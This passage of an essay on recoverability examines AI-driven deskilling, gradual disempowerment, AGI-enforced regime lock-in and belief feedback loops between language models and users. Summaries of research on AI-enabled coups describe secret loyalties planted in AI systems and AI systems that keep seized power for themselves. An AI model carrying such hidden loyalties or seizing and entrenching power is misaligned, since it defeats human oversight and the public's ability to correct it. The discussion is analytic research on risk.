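Experiments outside medicine can separate the effect of AI from that of a busy clinic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. They randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the better-controlled of two such experiments, with 585 participants in the final sample, people who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved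 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants chose how to use it. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment shows an immediate effect, not a lasting loss of skill. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, and some may have lost interest.

People can depend on a tool for years without noticing until it is gone. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But the resulting paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, reports that the accountants and their company recovered by finding ways to cope.

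People who have never learned a skill are in a worse position than people who have forgotten it. The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a diagnosis may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some evidence suggests that AI can get in the way of learning. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those without averaged 67%.

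The loss would then grow as people retire. Suppose a hospital has 30 doctors who trained without AI and replaces one of them each year with a doctor who can't work without it. After 20 years, 10 of the original doctors could still teach the others to work without AI. After 30 years none could, and the hospital would have to find teachers elsewhere. If every hospital had done the same, no such teachers would be left. No study has yet followed people long enough to show whether this will happen.

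### When institutions stop needing people

People can also lose the power to change something without losing any skill. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI systems did 95% of a company's work, a strike by all the remaining employees would stop only 5% of it, however well they organised.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers, and companies have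 less reason to produce for them. Similarly, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in a skill once they believe AI will take it over, which would make them less able to compete even before AI could replace them.

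Kulveit and colleagues argue that the means of correction weaken one another, so voters may be unable to protect their incomes by passing laws. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, and the laws they obtain may increase their profits again. As with the village pump, people may be able to carry out a remedy early but not later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and on their account it could become so even if nobody set out to defend the new arrangement.

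The argument is plausible but largely untested. The main historical evidence against it is that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite enormous automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too.

People who don't work can also keep a good deal of influence. Pensioners, for example, are powerful in many democracies because they vote. However, they live among workers whom the state still needs, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state needed no workers. States funded by oil are perhaps a closer comparison. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy. That suggests people may be able to keep their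 influence if they secure it before the state's revenue stops depending on them.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve while human influence declines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If mass unemployment caused enough unrest or loss of demand to slow AI development, people would have more time to respond. They might use it well, but a long crisis could also weaken them further.

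### AI as a means of repair

AI also gives people new abilities, so it can make more changes recoverable. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they were using it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, mentions a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or outperformed well-trained physicians on tasks such as emergency-room triage. Current models are much stronger. The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026) that AI has improved her practice, though she worries about her students.

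Better diagnosis could help with other kinds of damage too, as it might have at Lake Veluwe or in the northern cod fishery. A village that can't pay a hydrologist or a lawyer may be able to pay for an AI system that does part of their work, though the village would still need an excavator.

For routine work, the gains can easily outweigh some loss of skill. Suppose the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had lost six percentage points of unassisted detection, as the Polish ones did, and then found polyps in 25.9% of patients without AI and 39.5% with it. They would still find more polyps overall than before if the AI worked on at least 44% of days. This is only an illustration, because the two studies counted different growths, but a hospital would soon stop using an AI system that failed on more than half of all days.

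Some skills may also stop mattering. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. On this view, the recovering agent is the surgeon together with the equipment, and that agent has become more capable.

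This reply is convincing as long as the equipment is there when the surgeon needs it, but weaker if the event that causes the damage also removes the AI. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power stations might also shut down the AI systems its engineers used to repair them. After a global collapse, survivors with a computer, a solar panel and a downloaded AI model could consult something with far more knowledge than the eight remaining experts in a rare skill. But the computer would eventually break and they could not make another, so they would have to write down what they needed and learn to do it themselves.

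The reply is even weaker if the AI is what has gone wrong. An official who can't check a benefits system without the AI that runs it has no independent way to discover the AI's mistakes. A second AI from another developer would help, unless both had learned the same error. Regular practice without AI is another safeguard. Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainee doctors periodically handle cases without it, much as American aviation authorities advise pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally and fly by hand. Performance drops somewhat on practice days, but people keep the ability to recover without the machine.

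Better diagnosis is only part of what people would need to counter gradual disempowerment. An AI system could show workers exactly how a company was gaining influence over their government and help them draft a law to stop it, but the workers would still need enough power over the legislature to get the law passed.

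## Changes that someone defends, and lock-in through advanced AI

The bream in Lake Veluwe kept the water murky only because they were looking for food. When fishermen caught most of them, the rest didn't try to stop the fishing. A government that has rigged elections is harder to deal with, because its leaders can find out what their opponents are planning and try to stop them. Anyone who wants to restore fair elections needs enough strength to overcome the government's response.

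An agent in this position can become much more powerful without getting any closer to recovery. Suppose a president has cancelled elections, and protesters can reverse this by bringing more people into the capital than the police can hold back. Each of the 20,000 officers can hold back 10 protesters, so the opposition needs more than 200,000 people. It can bring out 300,000, so it would win. Mobile phones then allow the opposition to bring out 600,000 people, but they also help the police reach trouble faster and hold back 400,000. The opposition would still win, by the same ratio. A few years later the police acquire drones and face recognition, which double their capacity again but don't help the protesters. The opposition can still bring out 600,000 people, twice as many as at the start, but it now needs more than 800,000 and would lose.

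The definition of recoverability can cover this case if it includes the opponent. Let B be the party that wants to keep the change, and Π(B) the set of policies open to B. With the damaged state, the acceptable states, the budget and the deadline as before, A's best chance of recovery is

R(A, B) is the highest probability of recovery that A can guarantee by choosing a policy π from Π(A), whichever policy σ B chooses from Π(B).

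New policies for A still cannot lower this number and new policies for B cannot raise it, but if both gain policies, it can rise or fall. So the earlier result that a more powerful agent is at least as good at recovery holds only while the opponent's powers stay fixed. The formula also assumes that B always makes the best possible reply, which is too pessimistic about most real governments.

B can gain from information alone. Suppose a city has two squares, the police can guard only one, and protesters win if they gather in a square with no police in it. If the protesters toss a coin to choose a square and keep the result secret, they have a 50% chance of winning. If the police can read their messages, the protesters have no chance, even though the government has the same number of officers.

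AI may shift this balance because people in power may be better placed than the public to use it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. Voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, and a government can weaken that threat by restricting what voters may say. Rulers often don't need force. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on rulers who keep courts and elections and use them to consolidate their power, and on people who comply because they think someone is watching.

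A regime that survives in this way is resilient in Holling's ecological sense, which doesn't depend on whether a system deserves to last. North Korea lost Soviet aid around 1991 and then suffered a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Power has passed from father to son twice, and the same family still rules. The economy recovered slowly, so the country's engineering resilience is poor, but none of these shocks changed its system of government.

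### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

Regimes have ended because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, could remove all these causes. They concluded that an institution built on AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, but not that anyone will build one. Their argument depends on three premises: people can store goals without the goals drifting, machines can enforce those goals, and the institution could be left with no outside rivals.

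The philosopher William MacAskill describes how such lock-in might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his scenario, a dominant country, company or alliance trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers, which also stop anyone from building disloyal machines, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. From time to time it reloads the original and uses it to check that the working systems, which learn as they go, have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

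The plan works only if the hegemon can give an AGI the goal it intends. Nobody can do that reliably today. If the hegemon tried and failed, the AGI might entrench some other goal, so failure would not necessarily prevent lock-in.

### Storing goals without drift

Digital storage is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going bad each year, and a caretaker compares nine copies every year and restores the majority value. An error survives only if at least five copies go bad in the same year, which happens to any given bit about once in eight trillion years.

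That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for disks in different cities but much less so for judgements. Suppose an AGI has a 5% chance of misreading its constitution on some new question. If five judges each had that chance independently, a majority would be wrong about 0.12% of the time. But five identical copies that see the same evidence will tend to make the same mistake. If they always do, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single judge.

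Letting the copies discuss the question may not help. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), language models that revised their opinions alone lost an average of 44% of the variation in those opinions over ten rounds. Models in groups lost between 70% and 86%, depending on how the researchers connected them. Converging is different from drifting from a starting point, and a hegemon might welcome the agreement because it makes factions less likely. But if the copies came to share an error, disagreement among them would no longer reveal it.

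Reloading the original deals with gradual drift, but a system trained in 2040 might have no settled view about a technology invented in 2140, much as Madison had none about wiretaps. It might also be too limited to audit far more capable successors, and its keepers would then have to choose between an auditor they trust and one that understands the systems it is auditing.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as do the values of software, which "consistently rots". This is a good argument against inferring stability from immortality, but a weaker one against the plan above, which adds backups, audits and a ban on rival designs. Software rots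 largely because the programs and machines around it change, and a world government could slow those changes if it wanted to.

### Machines that enforce

Every ruler so far has needed many people to obey. The coup that Soviet hardliners attempted in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler with robot soldiers would not have to worry about such refusals.

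*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later installs in its army and ministries. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup and break into other people's computers. Secret loyalties are more worrying when there are few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If armies bought from as few companies, a single hidden loyalty could affect many units at once.

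These schemes explain how a group might seize power, but seizing power is easier than keeping it for a thousand years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors give part of the explanation, which is that a ruler who no longer needs soldiers does not have to fear a mutiny. Courts, voters, foreign governments and rivals within the ruling group would also have to fail as checks on the ruler.

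A commenter on the report argues that coup plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power themselves. This makes a coup riskier for the plotters but does little to protect everyone else.

Factions might also survive in an AI-run state. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. But each copy would want to be the ruler himself, and Stalin did not tolerate rivals. An AGI whose goal is that everyone should obey a certain constitution would avoid this conflict, because all its copies would share that goal. A regime built on a constitution might therefore be more stable than one built on a person.

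MacAskill thinks rulers might eventually need little enforcement. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their designers could choose the systems' goals, including preserving the regime. If nobody wanted to rebel, the rulers would not need the drones in the invented capital.

### Rivals, shocks and the record so far

A regime can last indefinitely only if no outsider can overthrow it. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could dominate all the others, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He adds that even several powers could lock in their relations with each other if defence became much easier than attack, or if they built AGI systems to enforce a treaty.

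Hanson doubts that any development will be fast enough for one organisation to take over the world, and he can easily imagine many immortal powers competing. The argument doesn't strictly need that speed, since a slow race can also have a winner. But a slow race gives the other competitors time to form alliances, steal designs or build on models whose weights a developer has released.

Competition might not keep values open to change either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if people learned to control AI, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that favour growth and power for their own sake. The outcome would then be settled even though no ruler had chosen it. MacAskill wanted international institutions to limit such competition while people reflect on what they value, and he recognised the paradox of locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies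 that a central body strong enough to do this could itself become the permanent power. Both dangers are real. Giving the institution a fixed end date and several independent overseers would reduce the danger Hanson describes but not remove it.

History gives some reason to doubt that regimes are as permanent as they look. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, finds that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were reversed after democracy had broken down. These reversals came on average within five years of the start of the decline. Over the last 30 years, countries restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns, though many of those recoveries did not last.

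Hungary is a recent example. In August 2025 MacAskill listed it among countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching themselves. Eight months later voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power, as Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reports. The winner, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Orbán's party, Fidesz, until two years earlier. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Magyar's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament. Fidesz had written many of its policies into laws that only two-thirds of parliament can change. An opposition with 55% of the seats could have taken office but not changed those laws, so whether they were reversible depended on the size of the winner's majority.

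Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises research by V-Dem's analysts on eight countries that stopped or reversed democratic decline. Limits on the executive, mass protest, a change of government, an opposition that united with civil society, and support from abroad seemed to help. The analysts chose countries that had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often the same conditions failed to stop a decline. All of these conditions depend on people or institutions that the ruler doesn't control, and an AI-run regime would try to eliminate those. The record is therefore good evidence about regimes that depend on people, but much weaker evidence about AI-run regimes that don't.

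### How safe a permanent regime has to be

A regime is likely to last a very long time only if its risk of falling in any one year is extremely low. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million or less.

MacAskill replies that rulers needn't achieve this at once. They might secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have about a 17% chance (0.9^17) of getting through 17 stages, which add up to about 1.3 million years.

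The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that each stage can last twice as long as the one before at the same total risk. The yearly risk therefore has to halve at each stage, from about 1% in the first decade to less than one in five million in the seventeenth stage. Old dynasties did not become safer nearly this fast, because each new reign brought another heir and sometimes another enemy. MacAskill answers that advanced technology would remove these dangers one by one. Rulers could live indefinitely, predict floods and epidemics, and avoid careless mistakes. Once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new weapon would upset the balance of power.

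He may be right about dangers that someone can foresee. The risk from a shock that nobody has foreseen is harder to halve, and a regime that has banned dissent may be slow to learn of its mistakes. Nobody can put a reliable number on this. MacAskill is not confident that these developments will happen, although he expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value to be resolved this century. Even a much smaller chance would justify precautions, because the result could last so long.

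### Lock-in that nobody intends

Societies might also settle into fixed beliefs with no regime defending them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop between language models and their users. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of the models' opinions, and those opinions then enter the training data for the next models. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this doesn't require people to lose their jobs or their votes.

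In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly makes a noisy measurement, and everyone combines new measurements with what others believe. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The people treat the AI as an independent source, but its belief is partly based on theirs, so they count the same evidence twice.

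The result depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Suppose 100 people use the system and both weights are 0.2. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by 0.2 and adds up the 100 contributions, and each person then takes back 0.2 of the total. Every round trip therefore multiplies their shared confidence by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing beside confidence that quadruples each round. If both weights were 0.05, each round trip would multiply confidence by only 0.25. The recirculated confidence would shrink away, and the group would eventually find the right answer.

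Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the group is certain to settle on a false value, though "false" here means only that it is not exactly right. The early measurements dominate, and if 100 people make independent, unbiased measurements, their average will usually miss by around a tenth of one person's typical error. The outcome is much worse if the early errors are shared. For example, a society that had built such a loop in 1700 might have locked in its views on slavery.

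Under the same equations, more evidence won't undo the damage while the loop is amplifying, but if the product falls below 1 and stays there, the old confidence fades and the measurements start to count again. A developer can lower λ₁ by training less on users' preferences, and users can lower λ₂ by trusting the system less. With both weights at 0.2, a developer acting alone would have to cut λ₁ to below 0.05. So in the model, the developer can reverse a locked-in belief alone, and users can if enough of them act together, but a single user can do almost nothing.

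Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion from an online debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, which summarised their opinions and reported back. On each of four topics, after up to 200 rounds, the group converged near one extreme of the range. The simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real people would behave. Some of the convergence may also come from the language models themselves, since the models in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* lost much of their variety even when alone.

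The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

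A trend that changes suddenly on the day of a switch is harder to explain by slow social changes, so these results are worth taking seriously. But a new version can differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to learning from users, and people may ask it for different things. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. An experiment that gave altered answers to some randomly chosen people for a year would be much more informative.

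Later papers study other parts of the loop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers' language narrows when they share one system, and treats personalised systems as a separate case. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that using AI can change the conclusions scientists draw, and that AI-written reviews are already changing the criteria journals and conferences use to judge papers. If so, AI could narrow opinion among scientists and reviewers, whose job is to correct other people's opinions. Neither paper shows that the narrowing is permanent.

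### Where the comparison with lakes fails

The belief loop closely resembles a green lake. In both, an internal process keeps the system in its current state, as when phosphorus from the sediment feeds the lake's algae, and someone with the right control can weaken that process. Regimes can also have alternative stable states, and a slow loss of support can leave them vulnerable to a small shock. MacAskill pictures history as a ball that rolls over hills for a long time before settling in a valley.

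The ball-and-basin picture misleads in several ways when people defend a regime. One is that a failed attempt to remove the regime can make the next attempt harder, whereas a lake is about as easy or hard to restore after a failed attempt as before. A government that survives a coup attempt learns who its enemies are. After soldiers failed to overthrow the Turkish government in July 2016, it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, which made another attempt harder.

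The warning signs that worked in Peter Lake are also less reliable in a dictatorship, because people hide their opinions. Hardly anyone expected the communist governments of eastern Europe to fall in 1989, and even many of the people who brought them down were surprised. A regime that reads private messages may detect growing opposition before its opponents know how much support they have.

Other differences favour recovery. Unlike the bream in a lake, a regime's officials can change sides, as Magyar did. A regime also needs people to come to work every day to run the prisons and count the votes, whereas a lake's feedbacks continue without anyone's effort. This dependence on people was the main reason to hope that past dictatorships would end. AI could remove it, since machines might maintain the regime as dependably as sediment releases phosphorus, while still planning against anyone who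 tried to change it.

We also can't list what recovery from a regime requires before we know who will attempt it, because the strength a challenger needs depends on how the regime responds to that challenger. Police who would shoot at students may hesitate before a crowd of retired officers, and voters who would never back an old opponent of Fidesz may back a former member. Even if we listed the regime's response to every possible challenger and called the list a property of the regime, it would have a separate entry for each agent, as the relational view requires.

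### Lock-in for whom

Most definitions of lock-in don't specify who would do the escaping. MacAskill rejects defining a locked-in society as one that cannot escape, because a country whose dictator could free it at any time, but never will, seems to be a central case of lock-in. Specifying who would do the escaping resolves this difficulty, since the country is recoverable for the dictator but not for anyone else. Predicting what will happen then also requires a judgement about what the dictator wants.

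MacAskill prefers the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. *What is lock-in?* lists other definitions. One requires that a property will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's own definition requires a single decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order.

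Suppose an AI-run government rules a country for 300 years, until a neighbour with better AI overthrows it. By any of these definitions the country was probably never locked in, since the regime was brief on the scale of millions of years and had a rival throughout. Yet ten generations lived under it and could do nothing about it. By the conditions Pols and Romijn set in 2013, the loss of self-government was irreversible for those people, provided they had reason to think nothing could replace what they had lost. Someone deciding how much to spend on the very distant future can reasonably ignore this case, but people deciding whether to accept such a government can't. It would be odd to tell them that they would not be locked in because a stronger power might arrive after their great-grandchildren were dead.

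A stronger successor may also end a regime without restoring what the regime took away. The Soviet army drove the Germans out of Poland in 1944 and 1945, but Poles did not get a government of their own choosing until 1989.

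## Whose capability a rule of caution should use

People usually have to decide whether to accept a change before they know whether they will want to undo it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it can then be sensible to prefer a reversible choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. For example, a landowner may have to decide whether to build on a wild valley before anyone knows how much people will value it. An owner who waits can still build if the valley turns out to matter little, but an owner who builds will learn too late if it turns out to be precious. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves it out. Sunstein distinguishes option value from the loss of something unique.

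A calculation shows how option value depends on the agent. Adopting a new technology brings an immediate gain of 4. Later everyone learns whether it will bring a further gain of 10 or a harm of 20, which are equally likely. An agent that has adopted it can avoid the harm by withdrawing, but loses c by doing so. An agent that waits gives up the 4 but adopts only if the news is good.

Waiting: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

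Adopting now: 4 + ½ × 10 − ½ × c = 9 − c/2

Adopting now is better than waiting only if c, the loss from withdrawing, is below 8. An agent that would lose 3 by withdrawing should adopt, because it can expect 7.5. An agent that would lose 12 can expect only 3 from adopting, so it should wait. The two agents face the same technology and odds, and neither is more timid.

If the immediate gain were 7 instead of 4, even an agent that could never withdraw would expect a net gain of 2 from adopting. The project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting would still be better because it yields 5.

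Waiting yields 5 only if the agent learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the ignorance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can also fail for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

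An agent can also pay to make its own choice more reversible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI and finds that a modular system lowers the threshold for committing to it. If the agent facing a withdrawal cost of 12 could spend 1 on a design that cut that cost to 4, adopting now would be worth 9 − 2 − 1 = 6, and the agent would no longer need to wait.

### Five candidates

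The calculation is simple when one agent adopts the technology, suffers any harm and pays for the withdrawal. Often these are different parties. Consider a company that wants to sell clinics an automated system for patient records. If the system turns out to corrupt the records, somebody has to take it out and rebuild them. With the same gains and losses as before, the answer depends on whose cost of withdrawal we use:

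| Whose capability | Cost of withdrawal | Value of adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 2 | 8 | Adopt |
| A national health agency | 6 | 6 | Adopt |
| A typical clinic | 12 | 3 | Wait |
| The smallest clinic | Cannot withdraw | −1 | Wait |

The best reason to use the company's capability is that the company makes the decision and knows the product. If it must also repair any damage, it has a reason to make the product easy to remove.

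But the company's 2 may be only the cost of switching off its servers. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its unwanted results. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but it still has their waste. An actor that could afford the repairs may also disappear before making them, as Sun Biofuels did in Kisarawe. After the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the public paid well over $100 million to deal with the acid and metals leaking from the site.

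International law refers to the capability of those who act, but for a different purpose. Governments agreed in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, to apply precaution "according to their capabilities". A rich state should therefore do more to prevent harm. Yet the calculation above suggests that a rich state can take more risks, because it can withdraw at lower cost. The two ideas are compatible as long as the rich state is risking its own lakes and clinics. If the harm falls on a poorer neighbour, the rich state's low cost of withdrawal is a weak reason for it to go ahead.

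Judging recoverability by the capability of the most capable party willing to help, here the health agency, avoids needless caution. Most people couldn't put out a serious house fire, but we let them have kitchens because a fire brigade will come. But many people may be counting on the same helper. An assessor who looked at the clinics one at a time would put the value of adopting at 6 and approve all ten. If the record system fails in all ten at once and the agency can rescue only three in time, each clinic has a 30% chance of rescue, and the value of adopting drops to 1.1.

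The clinics' own capability is a safer measure, since they will have to live with whatever nobody else repairs. Pols and Romijn define irreversibility by the means of those affected for a similar reason. Heart surgery is a hard case for their approach. Surgeons often stop a patient's heart for an hour or more while a machine pumps the blood, and the unconscious patient cannot restart it. If we judge by the patient's capability, the operation starts with an irreversible harm, and a cautious rule would forbid it. We allow it because the surgical team can restart the heart and has a duty to do so.

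An even stricter rule could use the capability of the least capable person harmed, since averages can obscure people who cannot recover. If 99 clinics could withdraw for 4 and one could not withdraw at all, the average value of adopting would be about 6.9, but that would not help the patients of the hundredth clinic. However, almost every change harms somebody who can't undo it. Under this rule, a town that moved a bus stop would have to consider a resident who was too frail to walk to the new stop and unable to get the old one back.

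This standard resembles maximin, a decision rule that picks the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with the rule using a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could turn out unacceptably badly, and the threat is realistic. Similar limits would make sense for a rule based on the least capable person rather than the worst outcome. Losing a bus stop would rarely meet them, but losing the only record of a patient's drug allergies might. Even then, the town or the company could often go ahead with the change and help the least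 capable person directly, with a minibus or a set of paper records.

None of these parties is the right one in every case. A rule could count the capability of a company or an agency only if that body has a duty to make the repair, has set the money aside and could help everyone affected at once. Otherwise the rule would count only what the people harmed could do for themselves. Such a rule would permit heart surgery, and would have required the mine's owner to deposit the full cost of the clean-up before digging.

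A capability that nobody has yet is the hardest to count. Suppose an agent can withdraw for 3 only if engineers invent the necessary method in time, and otherwise suffers the full harm of 20. Adopting now is better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 71%. Relying on future carbon removal is a bet of this kind. An agent making such a bet should also ask who would be harmed if it fails, since the people who chose to rely on the invention may be dead by then.

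### Rolston's maxim and buried nuclear waste

Rolston (1984), in *Just Environmental Business*, included among ten maxims for how companies should treat nature a reversibility maxim, which warns against disturbing an ecosystem so that "we" cannot later restore it. The essay appeared in a collection on business ethics, so "we" could be the company. A quarrying firm would then satisfy the maxim if it could restore the meadow it dug up. But the maxim also refers to what we may "later wish", and by then the firm may have closed, and the people who want the meadow may not have been born when the firm dug it up. A more recent essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, is also ambiguous about who would do the reversing. It measures reversibility partly by how far an action's effects would fade by themselves and partly by how far they could be reversed by "us".

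When harm lasts a long time, there is a strong case for using future people's capability as the standard, because they will suffer the harm and have no vote now. But we can't ask them what they would accept, and we don't know what they will be able to do. High-level nuclear waste is the extreme case. Bergen cites estimates that it has to stay isolated for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on how the fuel is used and reprocessed, and considers it difficult, if not impossible, to foresee how people will treat a waste repository over such periods.

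Most countries with a plan for this waste intend to bury it several hundred metres underground, but they disagree about how easy it should be to get the waste out. French law requires a deep repository to be reversible for at least a century. German law requires that the waste can be retrieved while the repository is operating and recovered for 500 years after the repository closes.

Supporters of retrieval point out that our descendants may discover a leak, invent a better treatment, or want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel. Germany already needs to retrieve some of its waste. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into Asse II, an old salt mine, with no plan to remove them. Water later began to seep in, and in 2013 parliament ordered the operator to remove the drums if it could do so safely. The operator has to build a new shaft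 and develop machinery for handling damaged drums before it can start.

Opponents reply that keeping a repository open requires pumps, guards and funding. If the responsible institution has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. An abandoned open repository would be more dangerous than a sealed one. Easy access would also help anyone who wanted plutonium for a bomb.

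Both sides assume something about how capable future people will be. If our descendants are skilled and well organised, access is useful to them, but they could probably also mine into a sealed repository. If they have lost our skills, they gain nothing from access and may be hurt by it. So it seems best to design a repository that stays safe even if nobody looks after it, and to close it in stages while the people who built it can still check how it is performing. Future people's safety should depend as little as possible on their skills, but it is less serious if they need skill to change our arrangements.

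This reasoning doesn't extend to every long-lasting change. A sealed repository needs no maintenance, but many other precautions do, and for those we have to assume something about the people who will maintain them.

### The best pace for adopting AI

Economists have used option value to ask how fast a society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

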